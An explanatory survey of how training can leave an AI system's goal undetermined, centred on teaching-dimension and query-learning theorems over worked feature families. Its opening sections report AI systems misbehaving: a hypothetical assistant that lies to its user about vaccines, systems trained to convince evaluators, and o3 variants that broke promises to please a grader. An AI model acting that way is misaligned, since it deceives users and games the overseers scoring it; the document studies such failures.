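# How many examples or queries it takes to identify an intended objective

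## Why training can leave a system's goal undetermined

An objective, or goal, is a rule for rating how good each situation or outcome is. Developers rarely write this rule into a machine-learning system directly. They show the system examples of good and bad results, or score its behavior, and an algorithm adjusts the system until the scores are high. This determines how the system behaves in the situations that came up in training. Its behavior in other situations depends on which rule it learned, and usually many different rules would have earned the same scores.

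Learning theorists measure what it takes to close that gap in two ways. The first is to count the well-chosen examples needed to rule out every goal except the intended one, as Goldman and Kearns (1992) did for a range of simple rules in *On the Complexity of Teaching*. The second is to count the questions a learner has to ask when nobody knows which examples to choose. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes several kinds of question a learner might use. Both counts depend heavily on which goals were possible to begin with.

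### Two goals with the same training record

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that learns to arrange Alice's social life. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, Alice usually meets her friends over dinner, so the assistant books restaurants. Two goals fit this record equally well: "meet wherever Alice prefers" and "meet in a restaurant". Both lead to the same bookings, so no score that Alice gives can favour one over the other. When the pandemic arrives, Alice wants video calls, but an assistant with the restaurant goal keeps reserving tables. In the paper's example dialogue, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. The assistant may know what Alice wants, but it has learned to pursue a different goal.

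Another thousand training examples of dinners before the pandemic would not have separated the two goals. That requires a distinguishing situation, meaning one in which two goals that agreed in training call for different behaviour. Every training set holds many features of the world constant without anyone deciding to. Shah and colleagues give the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in developed countries as examples.

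The same paper gives a smaller numerical example. An assistant watches Alice choose flights and tries to work out how much weight she puts on cost (*c*), stops (*s*) and flying at night (*n*). In one choice she takes a non-stop night flight at a price of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. In another she takes a non-stop night flight at 8 over a one-stop night flight at 5 and a one-stop day flight at 7. If each chosen flight scores at least as high as the ones she turned down, then 3*c* ≥ *s*, *n* ≥ *c* + *s*, and *c* + *n* ≥ *s*.

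Alice's real weights are *c* = −1, *s* = −5 and *n* = −3, which satisfy all three conditions. So do *c* = 1, *s* = −5 and *n* = 2, which would mean that she likes high prices and night flights. Every flight she rejected had a stop, so her choices suggest that she dislikes stops but reveal very little about how she feels about price or flying at night. An assistant that learns the second set of weights fits all her past choices but books the flight she would like least from a later list.

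### Goal misgeneralization and badly specified rewards

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, after training in which that goal matched the intended one. Shah and colleagues require that, in the new situation, the system can still achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour does not fit that goal and does fit some other goal. Their definition concerns behaviour, so the system need not contain anything like an explicit representation of a goal.

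Goal misgeneralization does not include ordinary breakdowns, because the system must remain competent while pursuing the wrong goal. In one example, an agent in a simulated 3D world earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it learns to follow a partner that knows the order. When researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they instead gave it a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner around the obstacles and repeatedly collected penalties, although it could observe them. Only the second result is goal misgeneralization, and the agent scored far worse in that case than it would have by moving at random.

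A badly specified reward is a different problem from an undetermined goal. The feedback itself is wrong, so a system that maximizes it does what the designers asked for but not what they wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of each problem. In its example of misspecification, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. In its example of misgeneralization, an agent learned to collect a coin in a fixed spot and ignored the coin once it had moved. The feedback about the coin was accurate, but it did not determine whether the reward was for collecting the coin or for reaching that spot.

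In real systems it can be hard to tell whether training left the goal undetermined or rewarded the wrong behavior. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. Perhaps its training contained few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the training data. But the people who compared its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, and they may have rewarded such advice. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

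### Environments, policies and the set of surviving goals

An environment consists of the states a system can be in, the actions it can take, and the way each action changes the state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward function gives each state a numerical score, and an optimal policy accumulates the highest possible total score over time. Different reward functions can share an optimal policy, so watching optimal behaviour does not reveal the reward function behind it.

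Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Training is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies under every condition that occurs in training. If a training method may return any system that performs optimally under those conditions, it may return one that optimizes the wrong goal under all conditions, because that system also performs optimally in training. Such a system can do very badly by the intended standard when conditions change.

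One illustration is a program that learns to say whether code is correct from labels that a human engineer supplies. Even if every label is right, the goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit the data equally well. They lead to different answers on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to catch, and the engineer cannot label that code correctly.

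The argument depends mostly on the premise that the method may return *any* such system, but real training favours some over others. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then put them in mazes with pairs of objects they had never had to choose between. The agents' choices mostly followed a consistent ranking, and shape tended to count for more than colour. So something other than the reward determined the choices where the reward did not, but it may not favour the goal the designer intended.

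Training can also leave the goal undetermined when a few examples in the data do distinguish the intended goal from an alternative. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Training normally seeks the policy with the highest average reward, but in practice it stops at one that is close to the best. If a perfect run earns a reward of 1 and only one maze in a thousand has its cheese elsewhere, a mouse that always runs to the corner has an average reward at most 0.001 below the maximum. Training that tolerates a shortfall of that size may stop at this policy.

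Counting the examples or questions needed to identify a rule requires specifying the set of rules considered possible, called the hypothesis class or concept class. In the simplest setting, each hypothesis answers yes or no in every situation. A hypothesis is consistent if it gives the observed answer on every example so far, and the version space is the set of consistent hypotheses. A version-space learner may output any of them. For the flight assistant, the hypothesis class is every possible triple of weights, and the version space is every triple that satisfies the three inequalities. A membership query, such as "Would you take this flight?", asks for the correct answer in one situation chosen by the asker.

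### A worked example with 16 features

Suppose 16 yes-or-no features describe a situation completely. For Alice's assistant, they might include whether there is a restaurant table, whether the friend is free and whether the hour suits her. These features allow 2^16 = 65,536 situations, but only two occur in training: one with all 16 features present, which meets the goal, and one with all 16 absent, which does not. Even if training repeats these two situations a million times, it still contains only two distinct examples and leaves out the other 65,534.

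A rule has to answer yes or no in each of the 65,536 situations, so there are 2^65,536 possible rules. Each of the two training examples eliminates half of the remaining rules, leaving 2^65,534, a number with 19,728 digits. Few people would regard all of these as serious candidates, and the number of serious candidates depends on what one assumes about the learner. Four families of goals, all consistent with the training data, represent different assumptions.

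| Family | A situation meets the goal when | Number of goals |
|---|---|---|
| A | one particular feature is present | 16 |
| B | every feature in some non-empty set is present | 65,535 |
| C | any rule that fits the two training situations says so | 2^65,534 |
| D | the intended rule says so, or a copy of it that is wrong in exactly one unseen situation | 65,535 |

Family A makes the most generous assumption, that the learner has picked up on a single feature and we don't know which. Any two goals in this family disagree whenever one goal's feature appears without the other's. Family B lets the learner require several features together. There are 2^16 sets of features, but the empty set is excluded because it would make every situation a success, including the one with all features absent. Family A consists of the sets in B that have only one feature.

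Family C contains every rule that agrees with the training data. Family D is smaller. It contains the intended rule, whichever rule that is, and one altered copy for each of the 65,534 unseen situations. Each copy gives the intended answer everywhere except in its own situation. For Alice, a copy would be an assistant that respects her wishes every evening except under one exact combination of circumstances. Goldman and Kearns studied a class with the same structure, made up of one rule that returns yes for every instance and, for each instance, a rule that returns no for that instance alone.

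The four keep the arithmetic exact while the assumptions change, though none is a realistic model of a neural network. B and D contain the same number of goals, so if one needs far more examples or questions than the other, the size of the family cannot be the reason.

### Teaching, asking and testing

In teaching, someone who knows the target picks labelled examples that will lead a learner to it. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, describe a geologist who can sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic but cannot transfer that skill directly to a student, so she has to choose which rocks to show. The teaching dimension, a theoretical measure of this difficulty, is roughly the number of examples needed to teach the hardest goal in the class of possible goals.

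When the learner makes the queries, it chooses the situations and a person supplies the answers, which is much easier for the person. Alice may be unable to write down her preferences or tell which evenings would be informative, yet still be able to say whether she would enjoy a particular one. In the 16-feature example, the learner picks a combination of features and the person says whether it meets the goal.

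Once a system has finished learning, a tester can check whether its goal is the intended one. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a driver's test. The tester poses situations and checks the system's answers against the intended goal. The result is only pass or fail, so the tester doesn't have to find out which wrong goal a failing system has. Brown and colleagues also want a single test that works for any system, whereas a learner that asks about rewards tailors its questions to one agent.

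Examples that are sufficient to teach a goal can also be used to test for it. If a list of examples rules out every rival to the intended goal, then a system that answers the whole list correctly must have that goal, provided its actual goal was among those the tester considered. This condition is easy to violate. For example, a tester who assumes the system's goal belongs to family A, when it belongs to family D, can run the test without error and still draw the wrong conclusion.

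Testing also needs the system's answers to show how it would behave outside the test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied language models that may have learned to please the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs in training, instead of doing what their developers intend. The two goals produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers had to create a disagreement between them. They worried that a capable model would recognize a stated disagreement as a test, so they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards.

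Two copies of a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training, had learned different things about what the grader rewards. The copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task broke an explicit promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that had learned that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version from the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%.

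The following sections are ordered by kind of evidence. They begin with theorems about teaching, learners that favour some hypotheses over others, asking questions, and reward functions. Simulations and studies of people who teach objectives come next, followed by experiments with trained networks and language models. The evidence ends with impossibility theorems about classes of goals so rich that no number of examples or questions is enough to identify the intended one.

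## Theorems on teaching by well-chosen examples

The problem is easiest when a teacher knows the intended goal and can show the learner any situation. The number of examples she needs is a lower limit on the number of questions a learner needs to ask to identify the goal. Goldman and Kearns observe that once a learner has identified the goal by asking, the answers it received rule out every other candidate, and a teacher could have given it the same answers at the start.

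### Teaching sets and the teaching dimension

Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, formalized the teacher's task independently of Goldman and Kearns, and the two definitions agree. Take a hypothesis class C and a target goal c that belongs to it. A labelled example is a situation together with the answer that c gives there. A teaching set for c is a set of labelled examples with which c, and no other goal in C, is consistent. Write TD(c) for the number of examples in the smallest teaching set for c. The teaching dimension of the class is the largest of these numbers:

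TD(C) = max TD(c), over all goals c in C.

The teacher may choose a different set of examples for each goal, but the set has to work on every learner that fits the data. This rules out secret codes. Zhu and colleagues describe one in which teacher and learner number the goals and situations in advance, and the teacher shows situation 4,012 to mean goal 4,012. With this code, one example is enough for any class with no more goals than situations, and its label doesn't matter. A learner that fits the label without knowing the code could end on any goal consistent with that label.

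A set of examples is a teaching set exactly when it contains, for every rival, at least one situation in which that rival errs. Such a set rules out every rival. If a set lacks such a situation for some rival, that rival is correct on every example, and a learner may end on it. Most of the counts below follow from this fact. A teacher never needs more examples than there are rivals, since she can pick one situation against each. If some rival differs from the target in exactly one situation, every teaching set must include that situation.

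### Finding the smallest set

Each situation eliminates the rivals that err in it, and the teacher wants the fewest situations that together eliminate every rival. This is the set-cover problem, and Goldman and Kearns proved that finding the smallest teaching set is equivalent to it. Shinohara and Miyano proved that deciding whether a teaching set of a given size exists is NP-complete. A fast method that always worked would therefore also give fast methods for a large family of other problems that most computer scientists consider intractable.

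Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, showed that the teacher's optimization remains NP-hard even for goals as simple as intersections of two halfspaces. Such a goal accepts a situation when two different weighted sums of its features both pass a cutoff.

A simple greedy method often comes close to the smallest possible number of examples. At each step, the teacher shows the situation that eliminates the most remaining rivals, stopping when none are left. According to *Greedy Set-Cover Algorithms* (Young, 2008), if no situation eliminates more than k rivals, this method uses at most H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k times the smallest possible number of examples. H(k) grows roughly like the natural logarithm of k, so with 65,534 rivals it is at most about 11.7.

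When an example eliminates m surviving rivals, the proof gives each of them a weight of 1/m, so the weights add up to the number of examples shown. Suppose a situation in the best possible teaching set eliminates k rivals. Just before the greedy method eliminates the first of these, the teacher could show this situation and eliminate all k. The example she shows must therefore eliminate at least k rivals, so the first rival's weight is at most 1/k. By the same reasoning, the next rival's weight is at most 1/(k − 1), and so on up to 1 for the last. The k weights add up to at most H(k), and summing over the best teaching set gives the bound.

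*Greedy Approximation* (Mount, 2025) gives an example in which the greedy method does badly. Two sets of 16 together cover 32 objects, and a third set of 16 contains half of each. If the greedy method picks the third set first, it can then pick sets that cover 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 of the remaining objects, using six sets when two are enough. Young reports that, under standard assumptions about computation, no fast algorithm can improve much on the logarithmic factor in general.

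The greedy method also needs a list of the rivals. For family C that list has 2^65,534 − 1 entries, too many to check one by one, so a teacher has to reason about the structure of the class.

### Counts for the four families

In family A, where a goal is a single feature, one example is enough to identify the goal. Suppose the target is "the friend is free". The teacher shows a situation in which the friend is free and the other 15 features are absent, and labels it yes. Every other candidate depends on an absent feature and would label the situation no, so the example rules it out. Without an example, 16 candidates would remain.

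In family B, let the target require r features, with r between 2 and 15. The teacher first shows a situation with exactly those r features and labels it yes. This eliminates every goal that requires any other feature. Then she shows r near misses, each with one of the required features removed, and labels them no. Each near miss proves that the missing feature is required. The teacher uses r + 1 examples in total.

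No smaller set works. For each of the r required features, there is a rival goal that drops that feature and keeps the others. This rival differs from the target only in situations where the dropped feature is absent and all the other required features are present. No situation fits that description for two different features, so the teacher needs r separate examples labeled no. She also has to rule out the goal that requires all 16 features. That goal is stricter than the target, so it gives the wrong answer only where the correct answer is yes, and ruling it out takes one more example, labeled yes.

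The count differs slightly at the two ends of the range. When r is 16, no goal is stricter than the target, so 16 near misses are enough. When r is 1, one situation labeled yes that has only the required feature identifies the goal. Goldman and Kearns give the general count for n features as the smaller of r + 1 and n, which would be 2 for a one-feature goal. The second example is needed because their class includes the rule that accepts everything, which family B leaves out.

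The greedy method finds these sets. For a target with eight features, the first example eliminates 65,280 of the 65,534 rivals. The near misses then eliminate 127, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each example eliminates at least half of the remaining rivals.

In family C, for every target and every unseen situation, the class contains a rival that differs from the target only in that situation. Every teaching set must therefore include all 65,534 unseen situations. *Modal Fragments* (2026) contains the same result for logical formulas. If a formula may combine n features freely with "and" and "not", only the full list of 2^n labelled examples singles it out, while formulas built from more restricted sets of connectives can need far fewer.

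To teach a faulty copy in family D, the teacher shows the one situation where it errs, with the copy's wrong answer. One example is enough, because the intended rule and all the other copies give the opposite answer there. To teach the intended rule, the teacher has to rule out each copy in the only situation where it errs, which takes examples of all 65,534 situations. After 60,000 of these examples, 5,534 faulty copies still fit everything shown.

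| Family | Number of goals | Examples needed to teach a goal | Average over the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 65,535 | 1 if r = 1; r + 1 if r is 2 to 15; 16 if r = 16 | about 9 |
| C | 2^65,534 | 65,534 | 65,534 |
| D | 65,535 | 1 for a faulty copy; 65,534 for the intended rule | just under 2 |

B and D are the same size, but B has a teaching dimension of 16 and D has one of 65,534. They differ because one example can eliminate more rival goals in B than in D. In B, a good example removes whole groups of goals that share a mistake. The copies in D have no mistakes in common, so the teacher needs a separate example to eliminate each one.

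### The hard goal in an easy family

Some theorists regard large counts like the one for D as a defect of the measure. Balbach and Zeugmann (2009), in *Recent Developments in Algorithmic Teaching*, discuss a class with the same shape as D, made up of the empty set and every set with a single member. They call it rather simple and note that its teaching dimension is nevertheless the largest possible. One remedy is to average TD(c) over all goals in the class, which gives less than 2 here. Lee, Servedio and Wan, in *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case*, take the same average for rules of the form "at least one of these s lists of conditions holds". They prove that it grows only in proportion to s times the number of features, although the worst case can be exponential in the number of features.

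The average of TD(c) over a class measures difficulty for a teacher who is equally likely to want any goal in the class. A designer who wants a system to learn one intended rule needs TD(c) for that rule. Family D has a lower average than family B because 65,534 of its 65,535 goals are faulty copies that a single example can teach, but TD(c) for the intended rule in D is the highest in the class.

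*Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (Moran, Shpilka and colleagues, 2015) recounts a more general result with the same limitation. Every finite class contains at least one goal with a teaching set no larger than log₂ of the number of goals. Such a goal can be found by picking a situation on which the goals disagree, keeping only the goals that give the less common answer, and repeating until one goal remains. Each step at least halves the class, which gives the log₂ bound. But the teacher doesn't choose which goal remains. In family D, the process ends on a faulty copy after one step.

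Adding a single goal to a class can greatly increase the number of examples a teacher needs. Goldman and Kearns also consider goals that may require some features to be present and others to be absent. With 16 features there are 3^16 = 43,046,721 of these, since a goal can require, forbid or ignore each feature, and none takes more than 17 examples to teach. If the class also includes a goal that no situation satisfies, teaching that goal takes all 65,536 situations, because for each situation there is another goal that accepts only that situation. Balbach and Zeugmann's figure of 2^n for this class includes the goal that no situation satisfies.

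Goldman and Kearns proved that when the teaching dimension is as large as it can be, one less than the number of goals, a single goal is responsible, and without it every remaining goal needs at most one example. They also suggest teaching that goal by first teaching a neighbouring one and then listing the situations in which the two differ. In D this would take one example and one correction, but the definition of a teaching set does not allow the correction because it is a statement about a rule. A teacher who can explain as well as demonstrate may need far fewer examples than these counts.

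### Thresholds and rectangles

Suppose Alice accepts any restaurant up to a certain price, in whole euros. A yes at 34 euros and a no at 35 fix her limit exactly, however many prices are possible. Zhu and colleagues treat the continuous case, with a cutoff somewhere between 0 and 1. To place it within 0.001, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples, or about 10 if it chooses its own questions, while a teacher needs two examples close together on either side of the cutoff. No finite set of examples fixes a continuous cutoff exactly, which is one difficulty with infinite classes.

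Goldman and Kearns prove that the teaching dimension of boxes on a d-dimensional grid is 2 + 2d, where a box specifies a range in each of d quantities. Suppose Alice likes evenings that start between 18:00 and 20:00 and last between two and four hours. The teacher labels two opposite corners yes: a start at 18:00 for two hours, and a start at 20:00 for four hours. Any box that contains both corners contains everything between them. The teacher then labels four points just outside the box no: 17:00 for two hours, 18:00 for one hour, 21:00 for four hours and 20:00 for five hours. Any box that contains both corners and extends past an edge of Alice's range includes one of these four points.

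The teacher needs every outside point because each one rules out boxes that extend past a different edge. If the teacher labelled only one corner yes, a box containing just that point would remain possible. A 20 by 20 grid has 44,100 boxes, and six examples are enough to identify any of them. A finer grid has more boxes, but six examples are still enough.

Shinohara and Miyano study goals that depend on how many of certain features are present, such as "at least three of these five conditions hold". For n features, a teacher needs at most 2n examples, which is 32 in the 16-feature setting. No fast algorithm can learn such goals from random examples and state the result as a rule of the same kind, unless fast randomized algorithms exist for all NP-complete problems. The teaching dimension does not include the computation a learner needs to find the hypothesis that the examples determine.

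### Teaching dimension and VC dimension

The usual measure of how much data a class requires is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of situations on which the class allows every pattern of yes and no answers. It governs how many random examples a learner needs to find a rule that is probably right in all but a small fraction of situations. Neither measure bounds the other, as two of the four families show.

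Family A has teaching dimension 1 and VC dimension 4. Suppose the features are numbered from 0 to 15 in four-digit binary, and each of four situations corresponds to one digit and contains the features whose numbers have a 1 in that place. The 16 goals then produce all 16 patterns of four answers. Five situations would need 32 patterns, and there are only 16 goals. Goldman and Kearns use the same binary code for their own example. They also show that the VC dimension can exceed the teaching dimension by only a limited amount, since the VC dimension of a finite class is at most log₂ of its size, a limit that Family A reaches.

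The teaching dimension can also exceed the VC dimension by any amount. Family D has a VC dimension of 1 and a teaching dimension of 65,534. Its VC dimension is only 1 because no copy is wrong in two unseen situations, so the class never contains the pattern in which both answers differ from the intended ones. Family B lies between these extremes, with a VC dimension of 15 and a teaching dimension of 16.

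The low VC dimension of D reflects a weaker standard of success than strict teaching, which must rule out every copy with an error. If a copy's faulty situation comes up often, a random sample will probably include it and eliminate that copy. If it hardly ever comes up, the copy counts as approximately correct and the learner may keep it. When all 65,536 situations are equally likely, a learner that picks any copy without seeing an example is already right more than 99.99% of the time.

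Shinohara and Miyano prove a theorem of this kind about strings of bits. Their class has a base rule that accepts only the empty string and, for each other string, a rule that accepts just that string and the empty string. For strings of up to 15 bits, teaching the base rule takes 65,534 examples, although a modest random sample is enough to learn any rule in the class approximately. They conclude that natural examples are more useful here than any polynomial number of examples a teacher could select. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the teacher, whose examples must identify the rule exactly, while the random learner only has to approximate it.

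Whether approximate success is good enough depends on how much harm the remaining error does. Goldman and Kearns mention a variant in which the teacher only has to eliminate rivals that are far from the target. On family D, the teacher would have to do nothing if distance meant the share of situations in which two rules disagree, but a great deal if one of those situations mattered more than all the others. The teaching dimension also drops sharply when the learner expects helpful examples. Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, prove that in one such model the number of examples needed for a finite class never exceeds its VC dimension.

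### What the theorems assume

According to *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020), a teacher in this literature usually knows the target, exactly how the learner represents the task, and how the learner learns. Alice, like most people who train a system, does not know all of this.

Correct labels matter more when there are few examples, because a smallest teaching set has no redundancy with which to detect an error. In family B, suppose the teacher shows the r + 1 examples for a goal with eight features and by mistake labels one near miss yes. The learner sees no contradiction, because exactly one goal fits the nine examples: the target without the feature that the near miss lacks. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, describe correct labels and exact success as the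 norm in the automatic construction of programs, whereas machine learning generally accepts noisy data and some misclassification.

The teacher must also be right about the learner's class. If she teaches an eight-feature goal with the nine examples that family B requires, but the learner's class is C, then 2^65,525 rules still fit. Or suppose the learner attends to a 17th feature that the teacher has never noticed and that is present in all nine examples. Then the target and the target with the 17th feature added both fit, and the teacher cannot tell this from the lesson. *Modal Fragments* gives an extreme version, a formula built from "and" and "or" that a finite set of examples can single out when only two features may appear, but not when further features are allowed.

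Every count also assumes that the teacher can show any situation. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with teaching from a pool, in which the teacher can use only the items she has. If the pool lacks even one situation, the intended rule in family D cannot be taught, because no example rules out the copy that errs there. The rule in family B can be taught from some incomplete pools, since a near miss still works if irrelevant features are present, but not from a pool in which every example has the same irrelevant feature. Alice's evenings before the pandemic formed such a pool, because every one included a restaurant.

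Finally, the learner is assumed to return any goal consistent with the examples, without preferring one over another. Balbach and Zeugmann point out the odd consequence that watching the learner's current hypothesis does not help the teacher. She already knows that its next hypothesis will fit the examples, and she can know nothing else about it.

Common training methods violate both parts of the assumption. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that fits a line through the origin with a penalty on steep slopes. With the penalty set to 2, the truthful example "at 1, the value is 1" gives a slope of 1/3 instead of the true slope of 1, and the teacher has to report a value of 3 to get the slope right. This learner does not fit its data exactly. Other learners do, but they favour some of the goals that fit, as the agents in Brown and Young's mazes did when they ranked shape above colour.

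A learner's preferences can make the true count much smaller, or leave the learner with the wrong goal after a lesson that looks complete. For family D, it takes 65,534 examples to be certain about a learner that might end on any copy, but this does not mean that a real system will end on one. A learner that tries the intended rule first and abandons it only when an example contradicts it would need no examples. One that tries a particular faulty copy first would need exactly one, but only if the teacher knew which copy that was.

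## Theorems on learners that favour some hypotheses

If a learner may end on any goal consistent with the examples, the teacher has to rule out every rival. If the learner instead always takes the highest-ranked consistent goal, the teacher only has to rule out the rivals that rank at least as high as the target. In Family D, each correct example eliminates at most one faulty copy, so a learner that ranks k faulty copies above the intended rule needs k examples to reach it, and k can be anything from 0 to 65,534.

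In most of the theory, researchers look for the ranking of hypotheses that lets a class be taught with the fewest examples, rather than starting from a particular learner's ranking. They then assume that teacher and learner both use the ranking they found.

### Teaching the easiest goals first

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, describe a ranking that Zilles and colleagues proposed in 2011. The teacher finds the goals with the smallest teaching sets and sets them aside. She then works out the teaching sets again, counting only the remaining goals as rivals, sets aside the goals that are now easiest, and continues until none are left. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples she needs for a goal along the way:

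RTD(C) = max over rounds t of the smallest TD(c) within C_t,

where C_t is the set of goals remaining at round t. The examples for a goal rule out everything that she sets aside in the same round or later, but they may also fit goals from earlier rounds. The learner therefore has to know the order and choose, among the goals that fit, the one that the teacher sets aside last.

In family D, each faulty copy needs one example, the situation where it errs, so the first round removes all the copies. The intended rule is then the only one left and needs no examples. The recursive teaching dimension is therefore 1, while the plain teaching dimension is 65,534.

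A learner that expects a helpful teacher has a fairly natural reason to favour the intended rule. A teacher who wanted a faulty copy would have shown the situation where it differs from that rule, so if no such example has appeared, the target must be the intended rule. This inference is valid only if someone chose the examples in order to teach. Nobody chose Alice's evenings before the pandemic for that purpose, so the lack of video calls among them is no evidence about what she wants once restaurants are unsafe.

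For Family B, in which a goal requires some set of features, the number of examples drops from 16 to 1. Goals are taken in order of how many features they require, starting with one, so the learner favours the strictest goal that fits. The teacher shows a situation with exactly the required features and labels it yes. This rules out every goal that requires any other feature. The remaining alternatives are less strict, so the learner rejects them without seeing a near miss. The number of examples does not drop for Family C, because each of its rules needs all 65,534 unseen situations and there is no easy goal to start with.

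Moran and colleagues compare the process to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. The comparison fits the order in which the teacher works, but the learner defaults to the goal removed last, which in family D is the hardest to teach without a ranking.

### Any order of preference

*Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) describes preference-based teaching, a more general model that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2017. The learner can rank the goals in any way that has no cycles. The examples for a goal must fit that goal, and the learner must prefer it to every other goal that fits them. The preference-based teaching dimension is the number of examples needed for the hardest goal under the best possible ranking. For finite classes, it equals the recursive teaching dimension.

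The two differ when the class is infinite. Suppose Alice accepts every price below some limit q, and q can be any fraction. No finite set of examples identifies such a limit, so the recursive process cannot begin. A learner that favours the highest limit needs only one example, the price q labelled no. Every limit up to q fits this example, and q is the highest of them.

### Private codes and the condition against them

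If a teacher and learner can agree on a strategy in advance, they might agree on a code in which each situation stands for a goal. Learning theorists call this collusion. In 1996, Goldman and Mathias proposed a condition to rule it out, which most later work has adopted. Kirkpatrick and colleagues state the condition in two parts. The examples must carry the labels that the target gives them, and a learner that identifies the target from those examples must still identify it after receiving further examples consistent with the target.

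A private code for family D violates the second part. Suppose that showing situation 5 with its correct label means "copy 7", and showing situation 6 with its correct label means "copy 8". Copy 7 errs only in situation 7 and copy 8 only in situation 8, so both fit both examples. If the teacher shows situation 5 and then adds situation 6, the learner has to stay on copy 7. If she shows them in the opposite order, the learner has to stay on copy 8. The examples are the same in both cases, so no learner can meet both requirements.

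Two goals clash when each fits the examples assigned to the other. Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove that an assignment of examples satisfies the Goldman–Mathias condition, with some suitable learner, exactly when no two goals clash. The argument above proves one direction. For the other, they describe a learner that looks for a goal that fits every example it has seen and whose assigned examples are all among those seen. If no goals clash, at most one goal meets both requirements. The no-clash teaching dimension is the smallest worst-case number of examples that any clash-free assignment achieves, so no model that satisfies the condition can have a smaller worst case.

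The no-clash model can need fewer examples than any ranking of the goals. Kirkpatrick and colleagues put four situations in a circle and let each of four goals accept two adjacent ones. Plain teaching needs two examples for each goal, and any ranking without cycles still needs two for at least one goal. The no-clash model needs only one per goal: "situation 1, yes" teaches the goal that accepts 1 and 2, "situation 2, yes" teaches the goal that accepts 2 and 3, and so on. Each example also fits one neighbouring goal, but that neighbour's own example rules out the goal being taught. The learner has to favour each goal over the one before it all the way round the circle, so no ranking can describe its preferences.

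The same trick halves the count for family C. The teacher groups the unseen situations in pairs and shows one from each. If the rule's answers for a pair are no–no, she shows the first situation, labelled no; if no–yes, the second, labelled yes; if yes–yes, the first, labelled yes; and if yes–no, the second, labelled no. No two of these choices clash, so one example per pair is enough, 32,767 in all. This is the minimum, because two rules that differ in a single situation clash unless that situation appears in the examples for one of them. Each rule has 65,534 such neighbours, so a rule needs at least half that many examples on average.

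| Family | Plain teaching dimension | Recursive or preference-based | No-clash | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 16 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| C | 65,534 | 65,534 | 32,767 | 65,534 |
| D | 65,534 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The learner in the family C example takes a "no" on the second situation as evidence of a "yes" on the first. This inference satisfies the Goldman–Mathias condition, but it is a convention that a learner is unlikely to have unless someone builds it in. Finding such conventions is also hard. Kirkpatrick and colleagues show that deciding whether a class has a no-clash teaching dimension of 1 is NP-hard, although deciding whether its recursive teaching dimension is 1 takes only linear time.

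### Bounds in terms of VC dimension

A class can have a VC dimension of 1 and still need 65,534 examples for plain teaching. Theorists have studied since the 1990s whether the same can happen when the learner has a helpful ranking. The answer depends on whether every class with a small VC dimension has at least one goal with a small teaching set. If every such class does, the recursive process can always find another such goal, because removing goals never raises the VC dimension.

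Kuhlmann proved in 1999 that classes with VC dimension 1 also have recursive teaching dimension 1. Doliwa, Fan and colleagues showed in *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* (2014) that the recursive teaching dimension is at most the VC dimension for many natural classes, including those in which the overlap of two goals is always another goal in the class. They also showed that there are rare exceptions, in which the recursive teaching dimension is larger.

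A class of only ten goals can need more examples than its VC dimension. In one such class, five situations are arranged in a circle. Five of the goals accept two neighbouring situations each, and the other five accept two neighbours and the situation opposite them. On any three situations one pattern of answers is missing, so the VC dimension is 2. But any two labelled examples that fit one of the goals also fit another, so every goal needs at least three examples. Combining m independent copies of this class gives a VC dimension of 2m and at least 3m examples for every goal, a ratio of 3/2. Hu and colleagues report that Chen, Cheng and Tang reached 5/3 using programs that solve large logical puzzles. Nobody has found a family of classes in which the ratio keeps growing.

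In the other direction, Hu and colleagues prove that a finite class of VC dimension d satisfies

RTD ≤ 39.3752d² − 3.6330d.

For d = 10, the formula gives about 3,900 examples, regardless of how many goals the class contains. Its constants are loose, since for d = 2 it gives 150 examples, while a separate argument gives 6.

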